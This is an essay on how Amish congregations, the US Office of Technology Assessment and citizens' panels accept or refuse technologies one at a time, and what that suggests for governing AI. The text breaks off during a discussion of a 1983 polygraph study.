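# Screening technologies one at a time: what Amish practice, technology assessment and public refusals teach AI governance

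## What it means to screen technologies one at a time

The Amish are a Christian people in the rural United States and Canada who travel by horse and buggy and limit their use of many modern technologies. They have no central authority, and each congregation makes its own rules. One congregation in Holmes County, Ohio, has banned smartphones and social media but allows e-bikes, flip phones, solar electricity and internet access through a religious filter. Its members do not drive cars, own televisions or connect their homes to the electrical grid. Erik German, in *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), describes the rules on phones, e-bikes and the internet as collective decisions of the congregation.

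The members arrived at this list by considering each technology separately and asking what it would do to their common life. A dislike of machinery does not explain the list, and neither does how long each device has been familiar, since televisions were common in American homes long before e-bikes became popular. *Selective adoption* means deciding whether to accept, refuse or restrict each technology by a standard the deciding group has chosen. The novelist Neal Stephenson coined the word "Amistics" for such choices, and the magazine New Philosopher traces the word to the Amish example. *Screening* is selective adoption in which the decision is binding, so the deciding body can refuse a technology or attach conditions to it.

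Screening technologies one at a time takes a group. Someone who deletes an app makes a personal choice that binds nobody else, and some Amish see such choices as the root of the trouble. The historian Steven Nolt recounts a 2014 talk to young people in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, by an Amish businessman who had given up his own cell phone (Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand* (2015)). The businessman argued that individuals cannot consistently make good choices alone, and that a phone with internet access hides their choices from everyone who might help.

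### The five parts

Any screening system has to settle who decides, what they judge, what standard they apply, what power they have to refuse, and how they can change a decision later. In an Amish congregation, the baptized men and women decide by equal vote, although the bishop manages the agenda and can slow a change down.

Choosing what to judge is surprisingly difficult. A rule can apply to a device, a capability, a use, an owner or a place, and Amish practice includes all of these. The smartphone ban concerns a device. Some congregations that Nolt visited in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania judged capabilities instead, and members gave up their cell phones for a box that carries calls over the cellular network but cannot handle texts, video or data. Other churches regulate use. They let members run an adding machine for business on electricity from a diesel engine, but not a television,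 although the same current could power either. Ownership matters a great deal, so a man who may not own a car may hire a driver with one. Limits also vary by place, and are tightest in schools, somewhat looser in homes and loosest at distant building sites.

A rule about devices can fail to keep out a service that people reach through them. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* retells a story from German's article about Lewis Wengerd, a 21-year-old whose church bans smartphones but permits flip phones. When his employer asked him to research an excavating machine and he had no computer to hand, he used his flip phone to call a number that connects callers to the chatbot ChatGPT. He broke no rule about devices, so his church would need a rule about chatbots if it wanted to keep them out.

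A community that judges technologies one at a time can still settle many cases by broad category and make finer judgements afterwards. Front Porch Republic's *Magnifica Humanitas, Artificial Intelligence, and Amish Country* (2026) argues that because the Amish long ago refused to own or drive cars as a category, they had room to work out when a member might ride in one, and would not have to start again with a Tesla.

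After three years of fieldwork, Ems concluded in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* that the Amish judge a technology by what adopting it would mean for the community, and care little what it is or how it works. In a 2007 article by Jameson Wetmore, summarised on the university website Peaceful Societies, a minister similarly says that the church tries to find out how an invention will affect its members as a people. *The Amish, and Strategic Norms around Technology*, a forum post, gives a second-hand example. A space heater in the living room is acceptable because the family gathers round it, while central heating lets everyone go off to separate rooms.

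People who judge a technology by the same standard can still reach different verdicts. Jalopnik's *Some Amish Communities Are Adopting E-Bikes Instead Of Horses* quotes two bishops from around Mount Hope, Ohio. David Kline says the Amish are fairly open to technology and refused the car because of what it would do to the community. Mart Miller shares that concern but opposes e-bikes, because he expects them to lead to the car and fears that children will never learn to handle a horse. His objection is largely a forecast, and anyone who judges a technology by its effects has to make such forecasts and can get them wrong.

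The power to refuse a technology may be weaker in practice than the rules suggest. Ems repeatedly met people who owned a cell phone even though their church had a rule against it. She thinks they had room to adapt while family and ministers kept watch, and she rejects the simpler explanation that they were exploiting loopholes. Even if she is right, a rule alone is poor evidence of what people do.

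Finally, the Amish routinely revise their rules. Twice a year, before communion, each congregation reviews its *Ordnung*, the mostly unwritten rules that govern, among other things, which technologies members may own or use. Those who want a change must justify it, but members often try things out in the meantime, and the church may later tell them to stop. The church can also decide against a technology that members have already adopted. Amish households in Lancaster County installed telephones in the early 1900s, quarrelled over gossip spread by phone, and disconnected the telephones together in 1910. Families later put up shared phone booths at the ends of farm lanes.

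Other bodies settle the same five matters very differently. The Office of Technology Assessment studied technologies for the US Congress until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. A *consensus conference* is a Danish procedure in which a panel of lay citizens questions experts and writes a public verdict on a technology. According to Perko (2025), the panel has 12 to 16 people, who prepare over two weekends. A drug-funding agency, such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, decides which medicines the public health service will pay for.

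| | Amish congregation | Office of Technology Assessment | Consensus conference | Drug-funding agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Baptized members, by vote | Expert staff advise; Congress decides | Lay panel advises; parliament decides | Appointed committee |
| What they judge | Device, capability, use, owner or place | Applications of a technology, usually at a committee's request | One disputed topic | One drug for one condition |
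| Standard | Effect on the community and its faith | Probable benefits and harms, with no fixed ranking | Whatever values the panel brings | Health gained for the money |
| Power to refuse | Yes, over members | None | None | Yes, over public payment but not sale |
| Revision | Review twice a year | A new study, on request | No set procedure | Review on new evidence or a new price |

Only the congregation and the drug agency screen technologies. The agency's refusal is narrower than the congregation's, since a patient with enough money can still buy the drug.

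The entry on the Office's standard is open to dispute. Richard Sclove argued in *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2010) that its analysts applied values such as efficiency, economic growth and national security without admitting it. By his account, they routinely asked how a technology would affect productivity but seldom how it would affect parenting or satisfaction at work. If Sclove is right, a body that declines to choose a standard still applies one.

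### How screening differs from its neighbours

Screening differs from safety licensing, though people often confuse the two. A licensing authority asks whether a product is safe enough, and a maker who meets the requirement gets the licence, whether or not anyone thinks the product will improve the life of the country. An e-bike could pass every road-safety test and Bishop Miller would still object to it. The Amish publication that Nolt quotes on cars concedes that driving one is "hardly wrong in itself", but objects that free use of the car leads to family members heading off in all directions.

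A moratorium temporarily bans a whole class of activity, usually until a set date or until somebody meets a condition, without distinguishing among the activities in that class. It can allow time for screening, but a government that declares one has not yet decided what to accept. The Amish usually do roughly the opposite, letting members experiment and then making some of them stop.

The precautionary principle is a rule for acting under uncertainty. Under the version governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A screening body can adopt the principle, and the Amish practice of placing the burden of proof on change resembles it. But the principle concerns how much evidence of harm a government needs before it acts, so it provides no standard for judging a technology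 whose effects everyone understands but some people do not want.

The last related practice is *technology assessment*, the organised study of a technology's likely effects to inform a decision. Assessors advise but cannot refuse a technology. The U.S. *Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, which set up the Office of Technology Assessment, intended legislators to use the Office's findings "as one factor" when they considered a bill. Hennen (2012), a practitioner defending the participatory form in *Why do we still need participatory technology assessment?*, grants that citizens' panels usually have minimal direct influence on political decisions, and that independent scientific advice in general fares no better. There are exceptions, such as the Danish conferences of the late 1980s, which Sclove credits with influencing parliament to limit genetic screening in hiring and insurance, though the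 refusal was still parliament's decision.

### Competitive pressure

Every group that screens technologies is affected by what others adopt. *Competitive pressure* is the loss of income, security, members or trade that a group suffers because others use what it refuses. A group that withstands one of these four kinds of pressure may give way to another.

Market pressure is the most familiar. Ian Wengerd, an Amish man in Holmes County who owns a metal-fabrication company with about 30 staff, said that if he had only a fax machine and voicemail, "I'd have to shut my doors." Harrison Dupré's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* takes the remark from German's reporting. This is one owner's estimate, and it concerns office technology in general more than chatbots. Ems met a furniture maker whose customers had moved their ordering online, and who kept them without going online by using a slower service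 that turns email into faxes.

Military pressure falls on states. A government that gives up a weapon risks defeat by a rival that builds it, and working longer hours cannot make up the loss. The Amish have no army and live under the protection of a state that has one, so we can learn very little from their record about this kind of pressure.

A group can also lose members, or a country its firms, to places with looser rules. But a group can lose members by allowing a technology, too. *Horse-and-Buggy Mennonites*, by Kraybill and Hurd, describes how this happened in an Old Order Mennonite church in Pennsylvania, whose beliefs were related to those of the Amish. In 1927 its bishop endorsed the automobile after years of debate. Half the congregation refused the communion wine he offered, and the church split.

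Trade and diplomatic pressure comes from other governments. An exporting country may treat a refusal as a disguised barrier to its goods and threaten to retaliate. A government may also hesitate to refuse a technology for fear of falling behind. Hennen observes that the European Commission's precaution conflicts with its aim of strengthening Europe in global competition.

### What counts as holding up

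Four tests determine whether a refusal *held up* under such pressure: whether the deciding body survived, whether its refusals stayed in force, whether it preserved the aim behind them, and whether it bore the losses they caused. A case can pass some of these tests and fail others.

The Office of Technology Assessment failed the test of survival, although it still exists in law. Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) notes that Congress stopped funding the Office but never repealed its statute, which left it without staff or a budget. Lewis Wengerd's call to a chatbot shows why the aim of a restriction needs a separate test. His church's ban on smartphones was in force when he called. Whether the call defeated the ban's purpose is less clear, because a spoken enquiry about an excavator is very different from the private, unfiltered browsing that worries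 Amish ministers. His brother John, who has internet access almost only at work, told German that he cannot lie in bed for half an hour asking a chatbot things. For John, at least, limiting where he can use the internet seems to be working.

The burden of refusing a technology is the easiest of the four to overlook. In upstate New York, members of the Swartzentruber Amish, a very conservative group, will not speak into a telephone, and they ask non-Amish neighbours to make calls for them. Their refusal has lasted, but their neighbours bear part of the burden. A group without such neighbours could not count on the same result.

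### Capabilities, uses and open-weight models

Artificial intelligence makes it harder to say what a screening body should judge. An AI model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data how to produce text, pictures, decisions or other output. A *capability* is something a model can do, such as finding software flaws, whether or not anyone uses it for that. A *use* is a particular application of a capability, such as face recognition by police. One capability can have many uses: a model that finds software flaws can help a company repair its own software or help a thief break into it. A law against break-ins leaves the capability available to anyone willing to ignore the law, but keeping the capability out of the model, if a developer can do it, also takes away the company's help with repairs.

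Revision is harder still once a developer releases an *open-weight model*, which anyone can run after downloading its weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. The chatbot that Lewis Wengerd telephoned runs on computers its provider controls, so the provider could end access at any time. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. The Lancaster County Amish could disconnect their telephones and reconsider, but a regulator who regrets the release of an open-weight model has no comparable option.

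### Why the question is live in late 2026

The idea of an Amish approach to AI is a few years old. Risse (2023), in *Learning from the Amish*, argued that technology and its regulation should be about as central to mainstream politics as they are to Amish life. Prospect's *The Amish approach to AI* (2024) called for an "Amish-inspired conversation" among scholars, after its columnist found that an AI tool could summarise research about as well as a decent graduate student. Some Amish have since tried generative AI themselves, though a local historian's estimates imply that they number at most about 2,000 of the roughly 40,000 Amish in the Holmes County settlement. Second thoughts about social media and smartphones have added to the interest. KOTA Radio's *America mocked the Amish and other groups over technology* (2026) took Meta's settlement of up to $17 billion, over claims that its platforms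 harmed children, as a sign that the smartphone restrictions of Hasidic Jews were less backward than they had seemed. The settlement makes it harder to defend adopting technologies before assessing them, though it does not show that the restrictions worked. Governments have begun to restrict particular uses of AI, and some developers have named *capability thresholds*, levels of capability at which they say they will add safeguards, withhold a model or stop.

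People who want more screening of technologies disagree about who should be in charge of it. Some would let communities set the rules, because communities know what they want to protect and have to live with the result. Others would rather have experts advise legislators, arguing that few communities can work out what a complex technology will do. Advocates of citizens' panels reply that the hard questions are about values, on which experts have no special authority. Opponents think screening is a mistake whoever does it, because rivals will adopt the technologies that others refuse, and because refusing a useful technology also does harm.

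## The case for community rules: how Amish churches decide

People who want communities to set the rules for technology tend to start from the Amish, whose churches have been accepting and refusing inventions one at a time for about a century. The writers who hold them up as a model admire different things. Jameson Wetmore, an engineer who became a social researcher, admires how carefully the Amish fit their tools to their values. Lindsay Ems, a media scholar, is more interested in the social life that the rules protect. Kevin Kelly, a former editor of the magazine *Wired*, visited Amish workshops and was impressed by how much their owners try out. Mathias Risse and Brian Boyd write mainly about AI, and want other societies to make decisions about technology together. Whether other societies can adopt any of this depends on how an Amish church decides.

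### From trial to rule

The church district, a congregation whose boundaries follow roads and streams, decides the rules. Elizabethtown College's *Organization*, a page from a reference site on the Amish, gives a district's size as 20 to 40 households, while Nolt puts it at roughly 16 to 20. Either way, the members know one another well. They worship in each other's homes every other Sunday, and a district divides as its membership grows. Districts with similar rules form affiliations, of which there are more than forty, and members of an affiliation often intermarry. Members also pay attention to what neighbouring districts think.

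A bishop, two or three ministers and a deacon lead each district. Men and women nominate male candidates from the church, according to Elizabethtown College, and the church then chooses by lot, believing that God makes the selection. The leaders maintain the Ordnung, the church's rules on clothing, schooling and leisure as well as machines. Under these rules, the Old Order Amish, the traditional main branch, forbid cars, televisions, radios, personal computers and grid power, according to Elizabethtown College's *Regulations*.

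At baptism, members vow to obey these rules, the Ordnung, for the rest of their lives, knowing that the church can excommunicate and shun anyone who breaks the vow. *Sinful Network or Divine Service* (Umble, 2003) explains the ideal behind the vow, which the early Anabaptists, the religious forebears of the Amish, called *Gelassenheit*. It means yielding completely to the will of God, and in daily life giving way to the church, its elders, one's parents and tradition. A member who holds this ideal has a religious reason, besides any fear of punishment, to give up a new machine that the congregation opposes.

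A machine has often been in use for some time before the church discusses it. In an interview with Quartz, Wetmore imagines a man who gets fed up with axes and starts using a chainsaw. His neighbours may give him stern looks, but no rule forbids it. At the next six-monthly discussion, the members consider how things have gone for him and whether they want chainsaws. Kelly describes the process a little differently in *Amish Hackers*, a 2009 essay on his website The Technium. In his version, the enthusiast first goes to the bishop and argues that the new technology suits Amish life. The bishop lets him try it, provided he is willing to give it up if the church decides that it is not helping him or is hurting others. His family, his neighbours and the bishops then watch him closely.

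Mobile phones were adopted this way, according to an anecdote Kelly repeats. Two ministers who also worked as building contractors asked to use them, and the reluctant bishops suggested that the ministers keep the phones in their drivers' vans. The arrangement seemed to work, and others took it up. A few Amish also got credit cards, but over time the bishops noticed people overspending and falling into debts that their families had to help pay. The elders ended that trial and banned the cards.

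Much of the deciding happens in conversation before any meeting. Ems found that ministers hold and prompt public and private talks with members, partly to learn how people feel and partly to sway them. As a consensus forms, the congregation adds the new position to the Ordnung. Sources disagree about how much ordinary members' opinions count. *The Amish, and Strategic Norms around Technology* reports a claim by David Friedman, who has written on unusual legal systems, that most people go along with their bishop. On this view the bishop is something like a dictator, restrained mainly by members' ability to move to another congregation if they are unhappy. The members' equal vote is evidence against this view, although Nolt notes that a bishop can quietly allow a change by ignoring it.

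Writers also disagree about whether the procedure favors or resists change. Nolt says the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants a change. Kelly says the Amish let enthusiasts try things until harm appears, and he contrasts this with the precautionary principle. Both can be right, because the twice-yearly review mostly reaffirms old custom. This makes existing rules hard to overturn but leaves people plenty of freedom to try devices that no rule yet covers.

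### Accepting a technology in part

Amish churches have several ways of accepting part of a technology, so they refuse far less than they would if they could only ban or allow it. The best known is to let members use what they may not own. Kelly points out that a man who hires a van and driver needs no licence or insurance and does not come to depend on the car industry. The deeper reason, according to Nolt, is that Amish churches see self-reliance as the main danger of technology. Someone who has to ask for a ride gives up control and owes something to another person.

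Churches apply the idea to much more than cars. A shopkeeper might lease a building with electric lights that she would never install at home. Some Amish have set up business websites from computers in public libraries. Nolt also mentions firms in which a non-Amish partner holds 51 percent. Because the Amish partner has given up control, the company can operate well outside the Ordnung. Nolt considers all this consistent, and he is persuasive about cars. The partnership is harder to defend, because an Amish partner with 49 percent of the company keeps his share of the profits from its machines.

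Churches are also stricter about the home than about the workplace, because the home is where children grow up and the congregation worships. Kelly visited a furniture workshop near Lancaster, Pennsylvania, that had one electric bulb, which the owner said was for visitors. The shop's many power saws, sanders and drills ran on compressed air from a tank filled by a huge diesel engine. But compressed air proved so useful that it spread to Amish homes, where it now drives blenders, sewing machines and washing machines.

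According to Nolt, the Amish prefer batteries and compressed air to the public grid because a family with a socket in every room can plug in anything, and so has in effect accepted new devices in advance. A family without sockets has to arrange power separately for each appliance, so it must first decide whether it wants the appliance. Elizabethtown College's *Technology* (2013) grants that outsiders may find such distinctions silly.

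Another advantage of compressed air is that it limits which appliances people can run, so nobody has to keep watch. A minister quoted by Wetmore, whose article Peaceful Societies summarises, said that no Amish person had yet worked out how to run a television with an air compressor. Steel wheels similarly let a tractor work in a field but make it impractical on a road. An inverter removes this safeguard because it turns battery power into the 110-volt current that ordinary appliances need. Bishops have generally permitted inverters in shops for cash registers and typewriters, MIT Technology Review reports. A shop with an inverter could also power a television, so keeping one out depends on members obeying the rules.

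### The telephone in Lancaster County

Umble counts fourteen telephone companies that local promoters founded in Lancaster County between 1898 and 1912. Newspapers praised the telephone for bringing farmers market prices and weather reports, and one journalist wrote that in times of sickness "it renders a divine service." But a tract that circulated in the region called it "a sinful network". Some Amish families put telephones in their homes, on party lines that connected them to neighbouring farms and let any household on the line listen in.

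Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone* quotes an Old Order man's account of what followed, one of the few in writing. Two women were talking on the telephone about a third, who had picked up her own receiver and heard every word. The quarrel came before the church, and the bishops and ministers concluded that if people were going to use telephones like that, they had better not have them. The leaders also objected that the telephone was unnecessary, drew members into association with outsiders and encouraged pride. Some families gave up their telephones and others refused, and the church lost a fifth of its members in the division of 1910.

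The telephone was probably not the only cause of that loss. The Old Order man supposed that there were other issues, and the group that left, later known as the Beachy Amish, says it did so mainly because it was unwilling to practise shunning. The Old Order Amish keep few written records, so nobody can settle the matter from documents.

The ban on telephones in the home has remained in the Lancaster Ordnung ever since, according to Amish America's *Do Amish use telephones?*. The shared outdoor booth came later, and it met the leaders' objections better than either a complete ban or free permission could have. A family could still call a doctor, but the long walk discouraged idle chat, the house stayed quiet, and no single household controlled the line. But business owners gradually moved their telephones closer to their shops. *Amish Workarounds* (Ems, 2014) summarises Umble's finding that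 over the twentieth century members came to see the telephone less as a threat and more as a necessary tool.

The Old Order Mennonites in the same county had access to the same telephone companies but decided differently. Their bishop, Jonas Martin, preached against owning telephones, and in 1905 he told members not to hold shares in telephone companies. Two years later the district's oldest and strictest deacon begged him not to let the church divide over the matter, and Martin gave way, allowing lay members but not clergy to have telephones. Umble writes that both the Amish and the Mennonite group thrive today, so keeping the telephone out of the home cannot have been essential to a church's survival.

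A congregation could also abandon a ban quickly. Atwood, reviewing Umble's book on the telephone, describes an Iowa congregation of Amish Mennonites, a more progressive branch. Its minister dismissed two members in 1912 during a conflict over telephones, and the congregation split in 1914. By 1917 it had installed a telephone in its church building.

### Refrigerators in northern Indiana

Ems also reports a 1992 study by Cong of a dispute over kerosene refrigerators, which need no electricity. In the 1980s, most members of a settlement in northern Indiana favoured them, but some church leaders did not. Many of the churches eventually accepted the refrigerators after much conflict. One conservative bishop lost his position, and a small group left for southern Michigan to live under stricter rules.

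Cong thought that accepting the refrigerator helped keep the majority together, and that members could accept it because it did not affect any key feature of Amish life. His list of these features includes worship at home, buggies, horses in the fields, plain clothes and doing without cars and electricity. Everyone can see these things, whereas only visitors to the house see the refrigerator. Wetmore says that the Amish choose technologies partly to support their values and partly to remain visibly different from their neighbours. In Indiana, remaining visibly different seems to have mattered more, since Ems's summary contains no prediction of how a refrigerator would affect a family.

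Being easy to hide can count against a device. Kelly found that bishops worried about the mobile phone precisely because it was small enough to hide. The churches' procedure depends on watching early users, and nobody can watch a user whose phone is in his pocket. A chatbot on a phone would be at least as hard to observe.

The two disputes give mixed support to Friedman's claim about dictatorial bishops. In the telephone account, the bishops and ministers decide, with no mention of a vote. In Indiana, the members got their way over the objections of some leaders, and a bishop left. The disputes better support Friedman's claim about leaving. Each time, the people who lost the argument moved to a church that suited them better, and those who remained could then agree. A country that wants to settle a dispute about technology cannot count on the minority to leave.

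### What admirers would carry over to AI

In *Why We Need Amistics for AI* (The New Atlantis, 2024), Boyd criticizes public debate for developing an ethics for a technology only after it has spread. Boyd wants communities to decide first what kind of life they want, then ask which kinds of AI would serve it, and renounce the rest. The Amish standard is stricter. According to Wetmore's *Amish Technology* (2007), the Amish require every technology to reinforce their tradition, culture and religion, not merely be compatible with them.

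A community that starts from its own goals may still welcome very modern technology. Amish farmers whom Kelly met were enthusiastic about genetically modified corn, which makes its own toxin against an insect that topples the stalks. They harvest partly by hand, so broken stalks mean hours of heavy pitching, and the alternative was to buy expensive modern harvesters. The new corn let them keep their old equipment and keep the family farm going. Wetmore describes a similar calculation in the 1960s and 1970s, when American regulators began to require chilled milk and daily delivery. Some Amish communities turned to making cheese. Others wanted to keep producing milk, so they built propane-powered cooling systems. They would not work on the Sabbath, so they persuaded wholesalers to collect twice on Saturday. They could bargain sensibly because they knew which values mattered most to them.

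Boyd argues that such decisions belong to groups larger than a family and much smaller than humanity. A parent finds it easier to refuse a child a smartphone when the child's friends don't have one either. Boyd is doubtful about attempts to find values for everybody at once, such as an OpenAI-funded project by the Meaning Alignment Institute. A chatbot interviewed 500 people about how ChatGPT should answer contentious moral questions, turned their answers into short statements of value, and asked participants which value was wiser in a given situation. Of the participants, 89 percent agreed that the resulting map of values had treated their own preferred value fairly. Boyd calls this probably the best proposal of its kind, but he thinks that whoever frames the choices keeps the power. In a sample conversation, the chatbot gently advises a parent whose son hates his medication and is bored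 at school. Boyd himself might tell the parent to take the boy out of school, but he doubts that OpenAI would ever let the chatbot say so.

The argument works well for schools and families, but Boyd's first example of something to refuse is the lethal autonomous weapon, which no congregation can refuse on a country's behalf. He admits that he and his readers cannot stop governments from building such weapons, so he asks readers to press their representatives for partial limits instead.

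Risse avoids this difficulty by starting from the state. In *Political Theory of the Digital Age* (2023), the book that contains his chapter on the Amish, he calls for a political process in which innovations have to meet a high burden of proof, with broad approval nationally and internationally. Part of his case is that intelligent species may tend to destroy themselves with their own technology, which would explain why we see no sign of intelligent life elsewhere in the universe. Risse concedes in a footnote that, if this is correct, movements like the Amish must generally lose out. But he thinks climate change, gene editing and AI are reason enough for such a process, even without this argument.

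Risse and Kelly draw nearly opposite lessons from the Amish churches. Risse would have innovators prove their case beforehand, while Kelly says "you have to try things first" and give them up later if necessary. The Amish record is closer to Kelly's advice, since members were already using telephones, credit cards and mobile phones when their churches ruled on them. But his advice is only safe for people who can stop, and he doubts that the rest of us can do so together. He writes that individuals give things up all the time, but that he had seen no sign of "social relinquishing", in which a whole group gives something up and its members help one another do without it.

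Another proposed lesson is to let other people go first. "The Amish use us as an experiment," Wetmore told Quartz. When he asked one Amish man why he did not drive, the man told him to look at what cars had done to his society, and asked whether he knew his neighbours' names, which Wetmore did not. Kelly's impression is that the Amish adopt new technology about fifty years after everyone else, when it is cheap and its drawbacks are plain, although they began experimenting with mobile phones much sooner. Waiting leaves other people to bear the risks, and if everyone waited, there would be nobody to watch. Wetmore points out that the Amish go to modern hospitals when they are seriously ill, and so benefit from risks that others took. A separate problem is whether AI leaves any group enough time to wait.

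In an essay for Front Porch Republic, the historian Dixie Dillon Lane says that she cannot wisely judge every new form of AI that appears on her screen, even with a community's help, and expects that most people who try will give up. She would decide on broad categories first. A school, for instance, would decide whether generative AI has any significant place in the classroom, then consider exceptions. This would save a lot of work, but an early mistake about a category would affect every case under it, so revisiting decisions, as the Amish do, matters more under her proposal than in a case-by-case system.

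### Faith, size and shunning

One objection is that the procedure depends on conditions that most societies lack and would not want. Amish church members share a religious duty to yield, live in congregations of a few dozen households, and face excommunication if they defy the rules. Wetmore explains that someone who grows up Amish but never joins the church can come back for family birthdays, while someone who joins and then leaves loses all contact, even with parents and siblings. Ems calls the effects of shunning potentially devastating. She also notes that Amish children get relatively little formal education and that the communities strictly enforce gender roles.

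The history of the Beachy Amish suggests that shunning helps churches maintain their limits on technology. The Beachy Amish were unwilling to practise it, and they have since adopted tractors, electricity and cars. But this is only one group, and people who left partly to keep their telephones were presumably more open to technology from the start. Ems, by contrast, credits much of the restraint she saw in her fieldwork to teaching, example and the wish to be recognisably Amish. One of her closest contacts, a minister named Noah, used a smartphone and had a Facebook account. He cared more about how people used a technology than about whether they had it, and expected them to ask others to hold them to account.

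Those who recommend the Amish example mostly reply that other people can copy the method and leave the religion. Newport, in *Approach Technology Like the Amish*, describes the method as starting from what one values most and working backwards to ask whether a technology does more harm than good. Ems says nobody could transplant the Amish model wholesale, but recommends deciding collectively how to use smartphones, social media and AI. Wetmore thinks many people have already begun, by banning phones from the dinner table. The forum post that reports Friedman's views is more cautious. Its author tried to introduce a ten o'clock bedtime and failed because so many of the events he went to lasted until midnight. He suggests starting with households and small organisations, and with rules that need no one else's cooperation.

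These replies make the proposal more acceptable but also much narrower. The rules a family can follow without anyone else's cooperation, such as keeping phones away from dinner, are the ones that least need a community. A family cannot keep an AI system out of a parent's workplace or the agency that handles the family's benefits.

Boyd addresses the problem more directly and says that people must build a "we" where none exists. He looks to federalism and to subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that decisions belong at the most local level able to make them. He acknowledges that even the superintendent of a public school district may answer to too many people to have a coherent idea of what education is for. His boldest suggestion is that researchers build several AIs, each trained in a single tradition such as Orthodox Judaism or classical liberalism, instead of trying to build one wise AI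 for everybody. A chatbot would decline to answer certain moral questions until the user said which tradition the answer should come from. He does not trust Silicon Valley to do this alone and would like the Vatican, Israel and Bhutan to take part. Unlike a congregation of thirty households, all three have the institutions to attempt it.

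## The case for expert advice to legislators: the Office of Technology Assessment

A national legislature can refuse a technology on behalf of a whole country, which no congregation or school district can do. But few of its members have any scientific training. Supporters of expert advice think that elected representatives should still decide, because voters can remove them, but that they need their own technical staff. Without one, they have to rely on companies and government departments, which often want a particular answer. The US Congress had such a staff, the Office of Technology Assessment, from 1972 to 1995.

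### Why Congress wanted its own experts

In the early 1960s presidents asked Congress to fund enormous scientific programmes, including the Moon landings, and members felt unable to judge the requests. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees often took advice from the scientists who had thought of a programme and would spend the money. Representative Charles Mosher later told the House that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the experts in executive agencies. In *New Challenge or the Past Revisited*, Kunkle (1995) argues that Congress's wish for independence from the president did more to create the Office than environmental worries did, although controversy over pollution and a planned supersonic airliner was part of the background.

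Emilio Daddario, the congressman who developed the idea, wanted something closer to screening. When he introduced his bill in 1970, he said people had to learn how and when to apply technology and "how and when not to apply it." Industry leaders were alarmed, and critics nicknamed the idea "technology arrestment." The economist Larry Ruff told Daddario's subcommittee that nobody could work out all the effects of even past technologies, and that Congress would do better to charge polluters a fee. Daddario replied that his subcommittee did not intend to regulate "every gadget that comes down." Other members feared the Office would take over decisions that belonged to Congress, and the bill's manager assured them it would have no policymaking powers. By the time the bill passed, its sponsors had promised industry and their own colleagues that the Office would only supply information.

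### From request to report

A board of six senators and six representatives, half of them from each party, governed the Office. The chair alternated between the two houses. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss him early. The director also sat on the board but could not vote.

Any congressional committee chair could request a study, and so could the board, or the director after consulting the board. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996), most requests came jointly from a committee's chair and its senior minority member. If the board approved a request, staff recruited an advisory panel of experts and interested parties, hired contractors for parts of the research, and sent the work out for review. The board looked over the report before the Office released it. A full assessment usually took one to two years.

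At first, contractors did most of the writing, and congressional staff struggled to follow the reports. Peter Blair, a former assistant director interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, says the permanent staff therefore took over the writing and added the political context the technical reports had lacked. They also produced one-page summaries known as "Senator-sized".

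Blair says that the Office made recommendations in its very first assessment, decided that this had probably been a mistake, and never did so again. Later reports set out several options and the likely consequences of each. Recommending one would have required the staff to decide which consequences mattered most, which they considered a job for elected members. Offering options was also practical because, as Carnegie Mellon professor Jon Peha observed in a remark quoted by the Congressional Research Service, many members do not want to be told what to do and would rather see the pros and cons. The reports still involved value judgments, as Sclove complained, because the staff had to choose which consequences to study.

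The Office remained small, though its budget grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to about $21 million in 1995. Congress capped its permanent staff at 143 for the Office's last decade, but contractors and temporary specialists brought the total to around 200. It issued 755 publications, but many were background papers, case studies or workshop proceedings, so the number of full assessments was much lower.

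Most of the testimony about the Office's influence comes from its supporters. Houghton (1995), the Republican who chaired its board, says in his tribute *In Memoriam* that one climate study helped Congress evaluate more than 131 pieces of legislation. Another Republican told the House that a study of the Social Security Administration's plan to buy computers had helped save $368 million. Blair's example, from the energy programme he ran, shows more clearly why a legislature might want independent experts. In the 1980s most electric utilities were telling Congress that their industry would fall apart if it were opened to competition. The Office concluded that competition was technically workable if introduced carefully, and Congress later introduced it.

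The Office was much less successful at giving early warning, although its founding act made this its basic function. Its second director, Russell Peterson, drew up a list of future issues for it to study. The committee chairs on the board objected, because every study Peterson chose would use staff they wanted for their own requests. The Office therefore mostly studied subjects that a powerful member of Congress already worried about, and Congress could not count on it to notice technologies while they were still easy to change.

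### The lie-detector study

In February 1983 the House Committee on Government Operations asked the Office whether lie detectors work. Its Democratic chairman, Jack Brooks, and its senior Republican, Frank Horton, made the request together. The following month President Reagan authorised government agencies to require the tests when investigating leaks, and the Defense Department drafted plans to use them in vetting people for access to secrets.

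A polygraph, the usual lie detector, records breathing, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. No bodily reaction is unique to lying, so the examiner has to infer deception from the pattern. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983) appeared in November, nine months after the request. It was a technical memorandum, more limited than a full assessment, and it left out privacy and ethics at the committee's request. Its 12-member advisory panel included the president of a polygraph firm, a trade union official, and the psychologists David Raskin and David Lykken, who disagreed sharply about the tests.

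The staff reviewed 24 studies that met minimum scientific standards and found that examiners correctly identified from about 35 to 100 percent of the guilty. They concluded that the test did better than chance in investigations of particular crimes, though with considerable error. They found only four relevant studies of general employee screening, all with serious flaws.

They also explained why screening would produce many false accusations even if the test were very good. Suppose one of 1,000 employees is guilty and the test is 99 percent accurate. It will probably catch the guilty employee, but it will also fail about ten of the 999 innocent ones, so about ten of the eleven people who fail will be innocent.

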